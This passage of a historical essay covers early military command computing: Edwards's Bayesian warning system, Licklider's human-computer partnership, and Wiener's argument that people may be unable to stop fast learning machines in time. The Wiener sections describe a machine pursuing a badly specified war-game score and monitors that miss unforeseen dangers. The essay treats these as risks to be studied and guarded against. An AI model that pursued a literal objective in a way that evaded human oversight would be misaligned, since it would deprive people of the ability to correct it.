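Edwards's remedy was a *probabilistic information processing system*, or PIP. Experts would judge how well each report fitted each hypothesis, and a computer would combine their judgments by Bayes's rule. Suppose the question is whether the Soviet Union is about to attack, and the odds in favor start at 1 to 1,000. A report says that the Soviet army has canceled all leave. An expert is asked only how much more likely this report would be if an attack were coming, not how likely an attack is, and answers 5 times. A second expert gives a ratio of 4 for the recall of Soviet diplomats, and a third gives 2 for the sailing of some submarines. The computer multiplies the starting odds by 5 × 4 × 2, which raises them to 40 to 1,000, or about 4 percent.

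A commander would watch the result and could overrule the computer if its conclusion was absurd, though Edwards hoped this would rarely or never happen. He was also willing to let a machine choose the response. People would list the possible actions in advance and put a value on each outcome, and the machine would choose the action with the best average result. If putting bombers on alert loses 1 unit of value but prevents a loss of 100 units in an attack, a 4 percent chance of attack justifies the alert, because the average loss prevented is 4 units. Edwards's report concentrates on the diagnosis. He admitted that reducing the outcomes of real decisions to single numbers was the hardest practical problem.

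His main test was set in an imaginary 1975, in which China had won a border war with Russia and "President Goldneyfeller" led North America. The 34 subjects, mostly students with good grades, spent about ten hours learning about this world and six more practicing their task. They then worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 reports from radar, spies and satellites, and weighed the evidence for each of five possible wars against continued peace. One group judged likelihood ratios for the computer to combine, while the other groups combined the evidence in their heads.

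The groups largely agreed on which way the evidence pointed, but they differed greatly in how far they shifted their odds. When PIP's computer reached odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a war, subjects who kept running odds themselves reached only about 4 to 1, and those who estimated probabilities reached 4.6 to 1. Another group named a fair price for insurance against each war, which was the closest Edwards could get to existing practice, and their prices implied odds of 1.9 to 1. PIP also moved further toward peace when the reports were reassuring. Edwards concluded that PIP was more than twice as efficient as its nearest rival.

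"Efficient" here means only that the same evidence moved the odds further. The imaginary world had no true answer, so a system that overstated the strength of the evidence would also have scored well. Edwards acknowledged that he could not tell which group was least biased. Nearly all the reports were close to meaningless. He had removed strong warnings from the missile-detection radars because subjects who had just read that a missile was heading for New York could not accept it when the next report did not mention the city's destruction. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well people or machines judge strong warnings, which a warning center most needs to judge correctly.

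Tests with a known answer gave mixed results. In one of Edwards's own laboratory studies, PIP came close to the theoretical optimum and did far better than people who combined the evidence themselves. Researchers at the System Development Corporation asked subjects to work out which of three targets an enemy was bombing. PIP reached the right answer sooner than direct estimates did, but it did slightly worse than them in a more complicated version of the task. *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) presented the design to engineers.

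In a smaller experiment with 11 of the original subjects, the experts' judgments moved the computer's running conclusion less when they could see it. Edwards thought they were partly adjusting their ratios to get the conclusion they wanted. He recommended hiding it from them, but expected this to be hard to enforce in a real headquarters. Later research on automation bias studied other ways that seeing a computer's output affects people's judgments.

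Reports that depend on each other cause more serious trouble. If three agents independently send reports that each deserve a ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 27, but if all three heard the same rumor at an embassy party, it is still 3. Edwards wanted people to correct for this dependence, but he thought it would often be safe to ignore in data from technical sensors. That was optimistic, because one faulty computer can produce a whole screen of missile tracks that all agree.

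### Were people really too cautious?

Later psychologists questioned whether conservatism was a general fact about the mind. Wesley DuCharme, who had worked on Edwards's project, argued in 1970 that subjects avoided extreme numbers, and that their answers were close to correct until the odds passed about 10 to 1. This can explain only part of the bag result, since people said 70 to 80 percent and odds of 10 to 1 would be 91 percent. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy suggested in 1973 that caution is a sensible habit people bring into the laboratory from ordinary life, where reports are often unreliable or repeat one another.

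Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky went further in 1972, denying that people reason by even a weakened version of Bayes's rule. They argued that people judge by resemblance, which can make them far too confident. In 1992, Dale Griffin and Tversky reconciled much of the evidence with the finding that people pay too much attention to how striking a sample is and too little to its size. Four red chips in a row justify the same 30 to 1 odds as 8 red and 4 blue, because only the difference between the number of red and blue chips counts, but people find the unbroken run much more persuasive.

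In Edwards's design, the computer multiplies the experts' ratios together, so their errors compound. Ten independent reports that should each get a ratio of 1.5 produce odds of about 58 to 1. If the experts slightly overrate each report and give it a 2, the computer produces odds of 1,024 to 1. The bag experiments are sound evidence that people combine many weak clues badly, but they don't show that an expert can put the right number on a clue about a foreign government. The computer's arithmetic is of little use without that number.

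### What nobody in Washington knew

Fitts, Simon and Edwards mostly studied limits on what a mind can process. A commander also faces a limit on what anyone can know about an enemy, and people arguing for computers often failed to distinguish the two limits. The second limit hardly exists in the bag experiment, because the subject knows that there are two bags and what is in each. An intelligence officer may not know all the possibilities, and the enemy may be choosing which evidence the officer sees.

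*Pearl Harbor* (1962), by Roberta Wohlstetter, is the classic account of the second limit. Wohlstetter worked for RAND. The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst* reports that she had finished the book five years earlier, but the National Security Agency blocked it until the Kennedy administration found nothing objectionable. She wanted to explain how Japan could surprise the United States in 1941 even though the United States was reading top-secret Japanese codes. She called a clue that pointed to a particular danger a *signal*, and the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around it *noise*. The signals of an attack on Hawaii are easy to pick out afterward, because everyone knows the attack happened.

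In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. American codebreakers had a translation by early October. The message now looks like a request for a target list, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and some officers took it for ordinary Japanese thoroughness. Suppose an analyst had started with a 1 percent chance that Japan was planning a raid on Pearl Harbor, and had judged the message twice as likely to be sent if there was such a plan than if there was not. Bayes's rule would have raised the chance to about 2 percent, and a faster computer would not have changed that result.

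More information would not necessarily have helped either. Navy radio analysts lost track of Japan's main aircraft carriers in the weeks before the attack. Carriers in home waters often could not be heard, and the attacking fleet was keeping radio silence to avoid detection, so silence was about as likely whether the carriers were in port or halfway to Hawaii. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and more reports of silence would have barely changed the odds that the carriers were on their way to Hawaii.

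The computer would also have needed the right hypothesis. Edwards acknowledged that his system "cannot invent hypotheses" and could only weigh those that people gave it. In 1941 many American officers expected Japan to strike in Southeast Asia or Siberia, and commanders in Hawaii worried most about sabotage. In *Pearl Harbor*, an article for the CIA, Northridge blames national stereotypes and wishful thinking. Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, blamed "a poverty of expectations". An analyst who thinks Japan incapable of raiding Pearl Harbor either leaves that hypothesis out or gives it a probability too low for any realistic amount of evidence to overcome.

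Faster processing would have helped at some points. On December 6 the Honolulu consulate told Tokyo that there was a good opportunity for a surprise attack. The Americans intercepted the message but had not translated it by the next morning. This was a failure of the first kind, caused by too few translators and too many messages, and machines are a reasonable remedy for it. But even this example, the strongest for speed, depended on a Japanese official putting the idea into words. Japan's leaders gave their final approval for war only on December 1, and they could have recalled the fleet after that. For most of the autumn, even a complete record of Japanese messages would have contained a plan rather than a settled decision.

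In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell treat warning as a choice about timing. An analyst can alert the commander now and risk being wrong, or wait and perhaps learn more but leave less time to act. Quick processing reduces the time lost by waiting, because the analyst can read each new report as it arrives. But the enemy largely determines whether the next report will contain anything useful.

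## Should a computer decide for the commander or help the commander think?

Around 1960, Americans who thought commanders needed computers disagreed about what the computers should do, and the Pentagon funded both sides. Some wanted to automate command by working out in advance how to make a decision and programming a computer to apply the method. Others wanted a partnership in which a commander would ask a computer questions and revise them as the answers came back.

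### Where one scientist's time went

J. C. R. Licklider made the best-known case for partnership. He had taken part in the 1951 review of Valley's air-defense plan, which needed "one psychologist and 20 physicists", he said in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988). He then helped start a group at Lincoln Laboratory that worked on how to display information to air-defense crews.

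In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider tried to record what he did during working hours. He reports in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He looked for information, calculated, plotted graphs and taught an assistant to plot them. Once he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had defined the noise level in the same way, so he had to convert their figures for several hours before he could see the answer, which then took a few seconds. Another time, he and a student could not make sense of about a hundred graphs until they spread them over the floor of a building and looked down from a mezzanine.

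Suppose a problem takes 100 hours, 85 for preparation and 15 for thinking. A computer that does the preparation ten times as fast cuts the total to 23.5 hours. However fast the computer is, it cannot cut the total below 15 hours unless it also does some of the thinking.

Licklider's record is weak evidence about commanders. He studied only himself, and he gave up his original plan because keeping the record was becoming his main activity. He was also a scientist who did much of his own clerical work, which a general's staff would handle. If the 85 percent applies to a headquarters at all, it probably describes the staff's time rather than the general's.

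### A battle that ends too soon

Most computers of the time did *batch processing*. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* describes how a user put a program on punched cards, left them at a computer center and came back later that day, or days later, for a printout. Licklider imagined directing a battle this way. The commander formulates the problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate. It prints 20 feet of numbers, which only suggest a tactic to explore by simulation, and by then the battle is long over. A computer a hundred times as fast would have saved less than six minutes, because nearly all the delay came from the way people had to use the machine.

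In Licklider's partnership, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw graphs. It would also make simple evaluations of possible actions when it had enough data for statistical analysis. This division of work resembles the list by Fitts and colleagues, but they compared people and machines one ability at a time, while Licklider expected the two to pass a single problem back and forth. For example, an officer might ask which roads can carry tanks after heavy rain. The computer shows three. The officer notices that they all cross the same river and asks what happens if the enemy destroys the bridges. The officer thought of the second question only after seeing the first answer, so a programmer could not have known in advance that it would be asked.

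People would also handle very unlikely events, which Licklider thought were too numerous to ignore. If 200 independent emergencies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on a given day, the chance that at least one will happen that day is about 18 percent.

Licklider thought commanders needed such a partnership more than business executives did. A company president could usually wait for a briefing, but a commander could not count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision. Generals could not easily leave their work to learn to type, so Licklider wanted computers that understood speech, with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words.

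Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He conceded that machines would eventually dominate thinking, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group, probably at one of the summer studies of 1957 and 1958, had estimated that machines could not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980, a date that proved too early. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, adding that the 15 might be 10 or 500. His case for keeping people involved depended on what machines could not yet do, and he did not argue that a person ought to make command decisions even if a machine could make them better.

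### An automated goal and a different budget

The Kennedy administration wanted better command and control, and in June 1961 the Pentagon's research office assigned ARPA to develop it. ARPA asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit body that advises the Pentagon, to study what computers could contribute. In *Computers in Command and Control*, published that November, the institute made an automated system the ultimate goal. It also found that people commonly overrated what computers could do at the time, and that a headquarters' personnel "must still be the dominant information processing elements".

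The institute's list of research topics served both programs. It included languages for communication between machines and their users, which a partnership would need, and basic research on pattern recognition, learning and decision-making, which automating a commander's judgment would require.

ARPA set up a computing office in 1962 with about $10 million a year and chose Licklider to run it. He recalled in an interview published by the Computer History Museum (2016) that he went to Washington to promote interactive computing. Most of the office's early contractors worked on *time-sharing*, in which one computer serves many people by switching rapidly between them. If 20 people each get a tenth of a second in turn, everyone gets a turn every two seconds, and a user who thinks for ten seconds between commands hardly notices the others. Licklider considered time-sharing essential because a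 large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought.

Eight of the first nine organizations that the office funded in 1963 worked on time-sharing, and four received money for artificial intelligence. The institute's report had not mentioned time-sharing, which suited command posts poorly because early time-shared computers could not run the detailed graphic displays that commanders needed. Licklider acknowledged in 1962 that cost was less of an obstacle in critical military systems such as SAGE. When Douglas Engelbart, an engineer in northern California, asked for money to build an interactive workstation around a local computer, Licklider instead had him connect a display to a SAGE-type computer in Santa Monica that was due to become time-shared. Engelbart later called the first year very unproductive.

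Licklider defended his program by arguing that the military would benefit later. Licklider (1963), in *Memorandum For Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network*, still called his office "ARPA Command & Control Research". He told its contractors that the armed forces needed solutions to most of the problems they would meet in linking their computers. One Pentagon official wanted him to spend the money on something quite different, and had a younger colleague draft a letter questioning the program's value. The colleague warned Licklider, and the two men agreed to forget about it. Licklider had a serious theory of how computers could help commanders as partners, but he spent his budget mainly on improving computing in general.

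Ivan Sutherland succeeded him in 1964 as director of the office, which had funded work on partnership between people and computers. Sutherland expected interest in this partnership to give way to interest in computers that dealt with the world directly. He thought automation would make the partnership obsolete, and asked what use a mathematician would have for a semi-automated laboratory if a computer could prove theorems by itself.

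Others, meanwhile, were trying to bring interactive computing into actual headquarters. Tack and Young (1963), in *Preliminary Investigation on the Application of On-Line Console/Computer Techniques*, studied how to add it to 473L, the command system at Air Force headquarters. In November 1962, engineers, psychologists and officials met at the First Congress on the Information System Sciences. Wilkinson (1965) reviewed the resulting book, *Military Information Systems, The Design of Computer-Aided Systems for Command*, in a naval research journal. "Computer-aided" in the subtitle was a more modest aim than the institute's automated system. Licklider was also modest in his paper for the congress, arguing that research on artificial intelligence would "come to grips with" some basic problems of command but not promising a machine that could command.

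### What an officer would hand over

Outside the laboratories, people usually based their arguments on speed. Computers and Automation (1963), a trade magazine, said that a commander's time for a "go" or "no go" decision had shrunk in ten years from days and hours to minutes and seconds. It expressed the hope that computers would let commanders decide on facts instead of guesses. But the fact a commander most needs may be missing from all the reports, as at Pearl Harbor, however fast a computer collects them.

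A Naval War College student wrote *The Role of Computers in Operations at Sea* (1961) when the Navy was about to test its first shipboard system for sharing radar tracks between computers. The system would also recommend weapons for particular targets, but the student wanted to go further and have computers make some decisions themselves.

The writer used two distinctions taught at the college to choose which ones. Herbert Simon had lectured there in 1957 on *encounter* decisions, which a sudden event forces on an officer, and *set-piece* decisions, which leave plenty of time for planning. Professor W. A. Reitzel separated *puzzles*, which have one correct answer, from *difficulties*, which have none. The effect of a nuclear weapon on a given target is a puzzle, while the policy for using such weapons is a difficulty. The paper lists six features of a decision to consider.

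| Feature | May be worth automating | Generally leave to people |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of problem | Puzzle | Difficulty |
| Repetition | Recurs in the same form | Happens once, unless planners can foresee it |
| Time | Encounter | Set-piece |
| Scope | A specific tactical problem | Long-term goals and broad policy |
| Level | Commander of a force, or below | Fleet commander, or above |
| Present method | One officer decides informally | A large staff follows a formal procedure |

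These features can conflict. Suppose a ship's captain has two minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. This is an encounter, which favors automation, but if the evidence is ambiguous it is also a difficulty, which weighs against it. The paper lists identifying aircraft among the decisions worth considering for automation, although in SAGE an officer did this. It also lists the decision to fire in ballistic missile defense.

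Many officers disliked the idea of automatic decision-making. The writer reports that it often met with "hostility, derision, or extremist views" and blames journalists for exaggerating what computers could do. One student paper is not enough to establish how common this reaction was, but the writer favored automation and had no reason to invent opposition.

The paper argues that commanders had already lost to their staffs the authority they might have feared losing to a machine. Their staffs passed them only a digested version of each problem. In the air defense of a group of ships, for example, a commander short of time had to accept much of the staff's work without question. If a computer made the routine decisions by a standard the commander had approved, the staff would have less to do and the commander could supervise the battle directly.

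But someone had to write the program, which in 1961 took many months. The commander would depend less on staff officers aboard ship and more on programmers elsewhere. The paper accepts this, and says that a commander must understand the program's criteria and take responsibility for the programmer's work, much as for that of subordinates who exercise delegated authority. This rule is sensible but hard to follow, because a commander can question a subordinate during a battle, while the programmer may be ashore and may never have considered the situation.

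### What the program leaves out

One of the paper's examples shows how well a computer could handle a puzzle. A carrier and a cruiser are sailing one behind the other. An enemy pilot can see two large ships on radar but cannot tell which is which. The carrier's chances of surviving an attack are as follows:

| Carrier's position | Enemy attacks first ship | Enemy attacks second ship |
|---|---|---|
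| Ahead | 60% | 100% |
| Behind | 100% | 80% |

A cautious commander would always put the carrier behind, where its chance never falls below 80 percent. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on an opponent's choices, gives a better answer. Suppose the commander chooses at random each time and puts the carrier ahead with probability *p*. Its chance of survival, in percent, is then

*100 − 40p* if the enemy attacks the first ship

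*80 + 20p* if the enemy attacks the second ship

These are equal when *p* is 1/3, which gives the carrier a chance of about 87 percent whichever ship the enemy attacks. (The paper adds that an enemy who departs from the best strategy will do even worse, but against this mixture the enemy's choice makes no difference.)

The calculation counts only the carrier. If the commander also cares about the cruiser and its crew, the program needs a number for the cruiser's worth relative to the carrier's. The writer admits that the armed forces had no valid scale for this, and calls the lack of one a formidable obstacle. Edwards had the same trouble putting values on the outcomes of an alert.

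Designers also needed to know what a commander and a headquarters did. *Organizational Models for Command Post Information Systems* examined how command posts were organized and what functions they served. The Franklin Institute, which studied command for the Army, sent questionnaires to 150 active and retired generals and built a composite portrait from more than 80 replies. The replies were better evidence than guesses, but generals may not accurately describe how they make decisions.

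### When the computer chooses the options

Decision support is supposed to leave the choice with the commander. But in the Navy's formal procedure, the staff already worked out the possible actions and predicted their results. *The Role of Computers in Operations at Sea* concedes that the choice could be "little more than a formality" after good staff work.

Suppose the officer with 144 ways to intercept a bomber sees only the best three on a screen. The officer loses nothing by not seeing plans that would get the fighter there too late. But suppose the program ranks plans by their chance of destroying the aircraft, and the officer is unsure whose aircraft it is. The officer would rather send a fighter to look at it first, but that plan never appears on the screen because it destroys nothing. The officer can choose only among three ways to attack. In effect, the programmer who wrote the ranking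 rule already made the decision to attack, perhaps a year earlier and without meaning to.

Support becomes delegation when the computer discards an option the commander might have wanted and the commander has no practical way to recover it. To recover it, the commander needs to know how the program ranks plans, be able to ask for others, and have time to do so. An officer with ten minutes and one of Licklider's interactive consoles could ask for plans that identify an aircraft before attacking it, but an officer with only a printed list or only 30 seconds could not. Knowing who gives final approval is therefore not enough to tell support from delegation.

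Licklider pointed out that when a computer suggests a course of action that agrees with a person's intuition, the computer's contribution is hard to separate from the person's. He noted that SAGE already suggested courses of action. He treated this as a problem for people analyzing the system, but it is more serious for an armed force, which has to hold someone responsible for the result.

The two programs also overlapped. History News Network's *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes machines that imitate human work from machines that work closely with people, but notes that imitation can be a means to partnership. Licklider's computer, for example, would take over plotting and searching so that people could think. The article considers close partnership the more revolutionary idea and the key to understanding AI's risks. That is plausible for command, because a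 machine that helps frame the question has more influence on a decision than one that only plots graphs.

Partnership takes time, though, and the usual reason for using computers was that commanders had too little of it. The Navy paper recommended that commanders be able to override automatic decisions, but it also suggested a time limit, so that human indecision would not waste the time the computer saved. For example, if a missile will hit a ship in 60 seconds and the defending missile needs 40 seconds to intercept it, the captain has at most 20 seconds to override the computer before its decision stands.

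## Could people stop a machine that acts faster than they can think?

An override is useful only if the commander can tell in time that the machine is going wrong. In 1960 Norbert Wiener argued that people might not be able to do this with a fast machine, even if its off switch worked perfectly. He also doubted that anyone could explain to a machine what winning a nuclear war meant.

### From gunnery to refusal

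Wiener was born in 1894, entered college at 11 and had a Harvard doctorate at 18. He taught mathematics at MIT from 1919. During the Second World War he worked on predicting aircraft flight paths for anti-aircraft guns. Gun directors calculated where to aim as if the target would keep its course, but pilots under fire swerved. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to predict the swerving statistically, from patterns in a pilot's earlier movements. Their method did little better than simpler ones, and the armed forces never used it, but the work led Wiener to the general study of feedback that he named cybernetics.

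After the war, Norbert Wiener stopped helping the military. When a researcher at an aircraft company asked for one of his wartime papers, he refused in a letter that *The Atlantic Monthly* published in January 1947. He wrote that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. When he gave his later warnings, he understood military computing well but had already decided not to work on it.

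### An off switch is not enough

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, set out an argument in the journal *Science* that runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines perform some tasks much faster than people, even when they are no more intelligent.
2. People can probably understand any machine eventually, but this may take longer than the machine needs to finish its task.
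3. To prevent a disaster, people need a way to stop the machine and timely information that they should stop it.
4. If the machine handles incoming data faster than people can follow, that information may arrive too late.
5. People may therefore have formal control of a machine and still fail to stop it when it matters.

Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the body sends no reliable signals about its position. The patient has the strength to stand and falls over anyway. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that it should have stopped six months earlier. In outline:

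*damage = damage per day × (days to notice + days to understand + days to switch off)*

If the factory makes 50,000 more bottles a day than it can sell, it has about 9 million unsold bottles after six months. A faster off switch would have prevented almost none of this surplus, because nearly all the delay was in noticing the problem.

The argument does not apply to every fast machine. SAGE's computers recalculated a fighter's course faster than an officer could check the arithmetic, but a controller could soon see that a fighter was flying the wrong way and send it a new heading. Wiener was most worried about action that was both fast and irrevocable. People need to notice a mistake while they can still correct it, and with a missile launch they may not.

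Machines that learn made the problem worse, he thought. His example was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. A simple program of this kind gives each possible move a score, such as

*score = a × pieces gained + b × freedom to move + c × squares controlled*

and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also goes back over games it has won and lost and changes the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, such a program could beat the person who had written it. The programmer had chosen the method for adjusting the weights but not the weights themselves, and might be unable to explain a particular move until long after the game.

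### Winning a nuclear war on points

Wiener thought that governments might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. He had a separate objection to this, which would hold even if the machine were slow:

1. A learning machine improves by studying a record of past contests.
2. There is no record of a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, and enough such wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity.
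3. The machine would therefore have to learn from war games, as officers do.
4. A war game needs a rule for deciding who has won.
5. If that rule differs from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points and destroys the country.

Suppose a game awards one point for each enemy base destroyed and deducts one for each American base lost. Plan A destroys 90 bases and loses 60, for a score of 30. Plan B destroys 30 and loses 10, for a score of 20, so the machine chooses plan A. If plan A also loses 40 American cities and plan B loses none, the machine still chooses plan A, because the rule does not count cities. Deducting one point per city would reverse the choice, but someone has to think of adding that deduction. The Navy paper of 1961 made a similar, smaller omission when it calculated how to protect a carrier but gave no value to the cruiser beside it.

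A bad scoring rule does less harm if people can watch the results and intervene. Wiener wrote that if they can't, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener had no direct evidence that either superpower was planning such a machine, and in *God and Golem, Inc.* he wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the idea. Still, the idea was not far-fetched. The Navy paper listed the decision to fire in ballistic missile defense among the decisions worth considering for automation, and in 1966 Ward Edwards was willing to let a machine choose the response to a warning.

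### The monkey's paw

Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) developed both arguments. He retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 on a magic charm and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. Wiener expected learning machines to be just as literal, delivering what people asked for rather than what they meant.

People usually avoid this trouble by pursuing a goal in stages and turning back if an early stage goes badly. They can't do that with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Its designers must foresee every step, so Wiener thought automation would demand more hard thinking from people.

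A second machine, as fast as the first, could watch for trouble and shut the first one down. Wiener discussed "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. He thought them useful against a danger engineers already understood but of very little value against one nobody had recognized. A monitoring machine has the same weakness if people must tell it what counts as trouble. In the war game above, a monitor that checked only for lost bases would let plan A go ahead if its limit allowed 60 losses.

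Wiener also suspected that some officials would welcome a machine because it let them avoid responsibility. A person who fears making a disastrous decision can blame chance, a superior's orders or a device that seems objective but that nobody fully understands. He predicted that whoever pushed the button in an atomic war would ease his conscience this way. He admitted that this motive was hard to prove in any particular case.

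He still agreed that military decisions now required computers, as he said in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report. He wanted what would now be called decision-support systems, which would show what might happen after a launch in many different circumstances and, above all, "when not to push the button".

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the central passage. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from rare malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

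Arthur Samuel's reply was a good answer to the idea that machines might come to dominate people, which Wiener had encouraged by citing the novelist Samuel Butler's predictions, because Samuel's program had no desire to win at checkers. But the reply is weak against the two arguments above, since neither requires a machine to have a will. A machine that carries out its instructions exactly can still act too fast for anyone to stop, and a bad scoring rule is dangerous because the machine follows it exactly. Samuel's phrase about intentions that follow by rule also covers consequences the programmer never foresaw, such as the weights his own program had learned. Wiener had begun his article by rejecting the claim that only what has been put into a machine can come out of it, so Samuel was partly repeating a view Wiener had already rejected.

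The exception for malfunctions also matters, because a rare fault that would only be a nuisance in a checkers program can be catastrophic in a missile-warning system. Computer faults produced false warnings of Soviet attack in 1979 and 1980.

In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier essays, Samuel (1981) still called these fears "largely unjustified" and accused Wiener's followers of blaming computers for human failings. He added that computers had grown far beyond the limits that had reassured Wiener in the early 1950s. Computers had done a great deal of good by 1981, as Samuel said, but that record is weak evidence about Wiener's worst case, since nobody had let a computer start a nuclear war.

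The two men disagreed less about blame than their tone suggests. Wiener told an interviewer in 1964 that if people let machines get the better of them, it would be suicide, not murder.

### Dreyfus and the limits of digital computers

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, made almost the opposite objection, that digital computers would never be capable of much of the work. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND, where Dreyfus's brother was a computer specialist, hired Dreyfus to evaluate research on artificial intelligence. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared the researchers to alchemists who had distilled mercury from what looked like dirt and expected to make gold next.

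Dreyfus argued that people rely on three abilities that a digital computer lacks. They keep many facts at the edge of their attention without examining each one. They can tell what is essential to a problem before solving it. They also tolerate ambiguity, making a word such as "danger" only as precise as the moment requires. He illustrated the first ability with a bet on a horse race. The horse's age and record usually matter most, but the result might depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarreled with the owner. Nobody could list every fact of this kind for a computer to check, and a computer that ignored them would sometimes do worse than a person.

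He sorted intelligent activities into four groups, and later systems have overtaken his verdicts on two of them.

| Activity | Dreyfus's examples | His verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation | Computers can do it | They did |
| Simple formal problems | Tic-tac-toe, checkers | Computers can do it | They did |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, go, hard proofs | Only to a small extent | Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a leading go champion in 2016, and AI has since settled mathematical questions that were open for decades |
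| Non-formal activities | Translation in context, distorted patterns, riddles | Digital computers cannot do it | Digital computers now do all three |

Much of command belongs in the last row, because working out an enemy's intentions is more like solving a riddle than playing checkers. Dreyfus therefore recommended, as Licklider had, that people and computers work together, and he thought this would be necessary until someone built an entirely different kind of machine.

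Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied furiously in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He described arranging for Dreyfus to play a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt, which won easily. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that this had been a statement of fact, not a prediction.

Papert's more important criticism was that Dreyfus ignored quantity. Chess has about 30 legal moves in a typical position and checkers about 7, so looking six moves ahead means examining about 729 million sequences (30⁶) in chess and 118,000 (7⁶) in checkers. A computer about 6,200 times as fast closes that gap. Dreyfus had treated it as a difference in kind and inferred a permanent limit from the small computers of the 1950s and early 1960s. Papert also pointed out that people, too, overlook relevant facts.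 A machine that is sometimes worse than an intelligent person at betting on horses may still be better than most people.

Dreyfus was closer to right about method. He observed that people usually learn non-formal skills from examples rather than rules, and AI became good at translation and pattern recognition after researchers stopped writing most of the rules by hand and trained systems on examples. But those systems run on digital computers, which he had said could not do these tasks.

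His racing example still partly applies to a headquarters. A computer can use only the information that reaches it, while an officer may know that a radar crew is exhausted even though no report mentions it. But that knowledge comes from being on the spot, and a general a thousand miles away lacks it too.

### Weizenbaum's refusal

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation, and he was disturbed by how much people read into it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers could perform them. The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* lists legal cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the examples.

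The AI researcher John McCarthy thought Weizenbaum's book claimed that computers could not reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) denied this in *A Response to John McCarthy*, quoting his own statement that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. He argued that a computer learns about the world without living a human life, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains his related distinction between *deciding*, which is calculation, and *choosing*, which requires judgment. For example, a computer might decide which of two routes to a town would lose fewer soldiers, but it takes judgment to choose whether the town is worth losing any.

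Weizenbaum also objected to research on speech recognition. He said its main sponsor saw it as a long step toward "a fully automated battlefield". Speech recognition would also have served Licklider's plan for generals to talk to their computers.

McCarthy (1976) argued in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* that when a program gives the Pentagon a wrong answer, the fault lies in the assumptions someone put into it, not in rational calculation. He also denied that a different experience of life prevents understanding, since deaf-blind people develop views of the world much like everyone else's. This example is weaker than it looks, because deaf-blind people still have human bodies, families and fears. His point about assumptions is sound, but it does not solve Wiener's problem, because someone must still find the wrong assumption before the machine acts on it.

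In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan thought that a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and is able and willing to override them. He thought programs should help by explaining their reasoning and answering questions about their assumptions. He preferred Wiener's approach of dividing work sensibly between people and computers to a ban on certain research. His advice about overriding programs is good for a commander planning next week's supplies, but it fails in the case Wiener described, because a commander with 20 seconds to decide can't use an explanation that takes two minutes to read.

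The hardest question for Weizenbaum's position is how many more soldiers would die if computers were kept out of battlefield planning. If a general's plans lose 100 soldiers in a typical operation and a computer's plans would lose 60, excluding the computer means 40 more deaths each time. A defender could reply that the general may study the computer's plan and still make the choice, but then the computer is part of the planning. Weizenbaum's case is stronger for choices about what a war is worth, because there is no agreed measure by which a computer could do better.

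### What better machines change

Some of these objections depend on machines being weak, so they lose force as computers improve. Dreyfus's is the clearest example, but the SAGE engineers' point about pattern recognition and Licklider's case for partnership also depended on this weakness.

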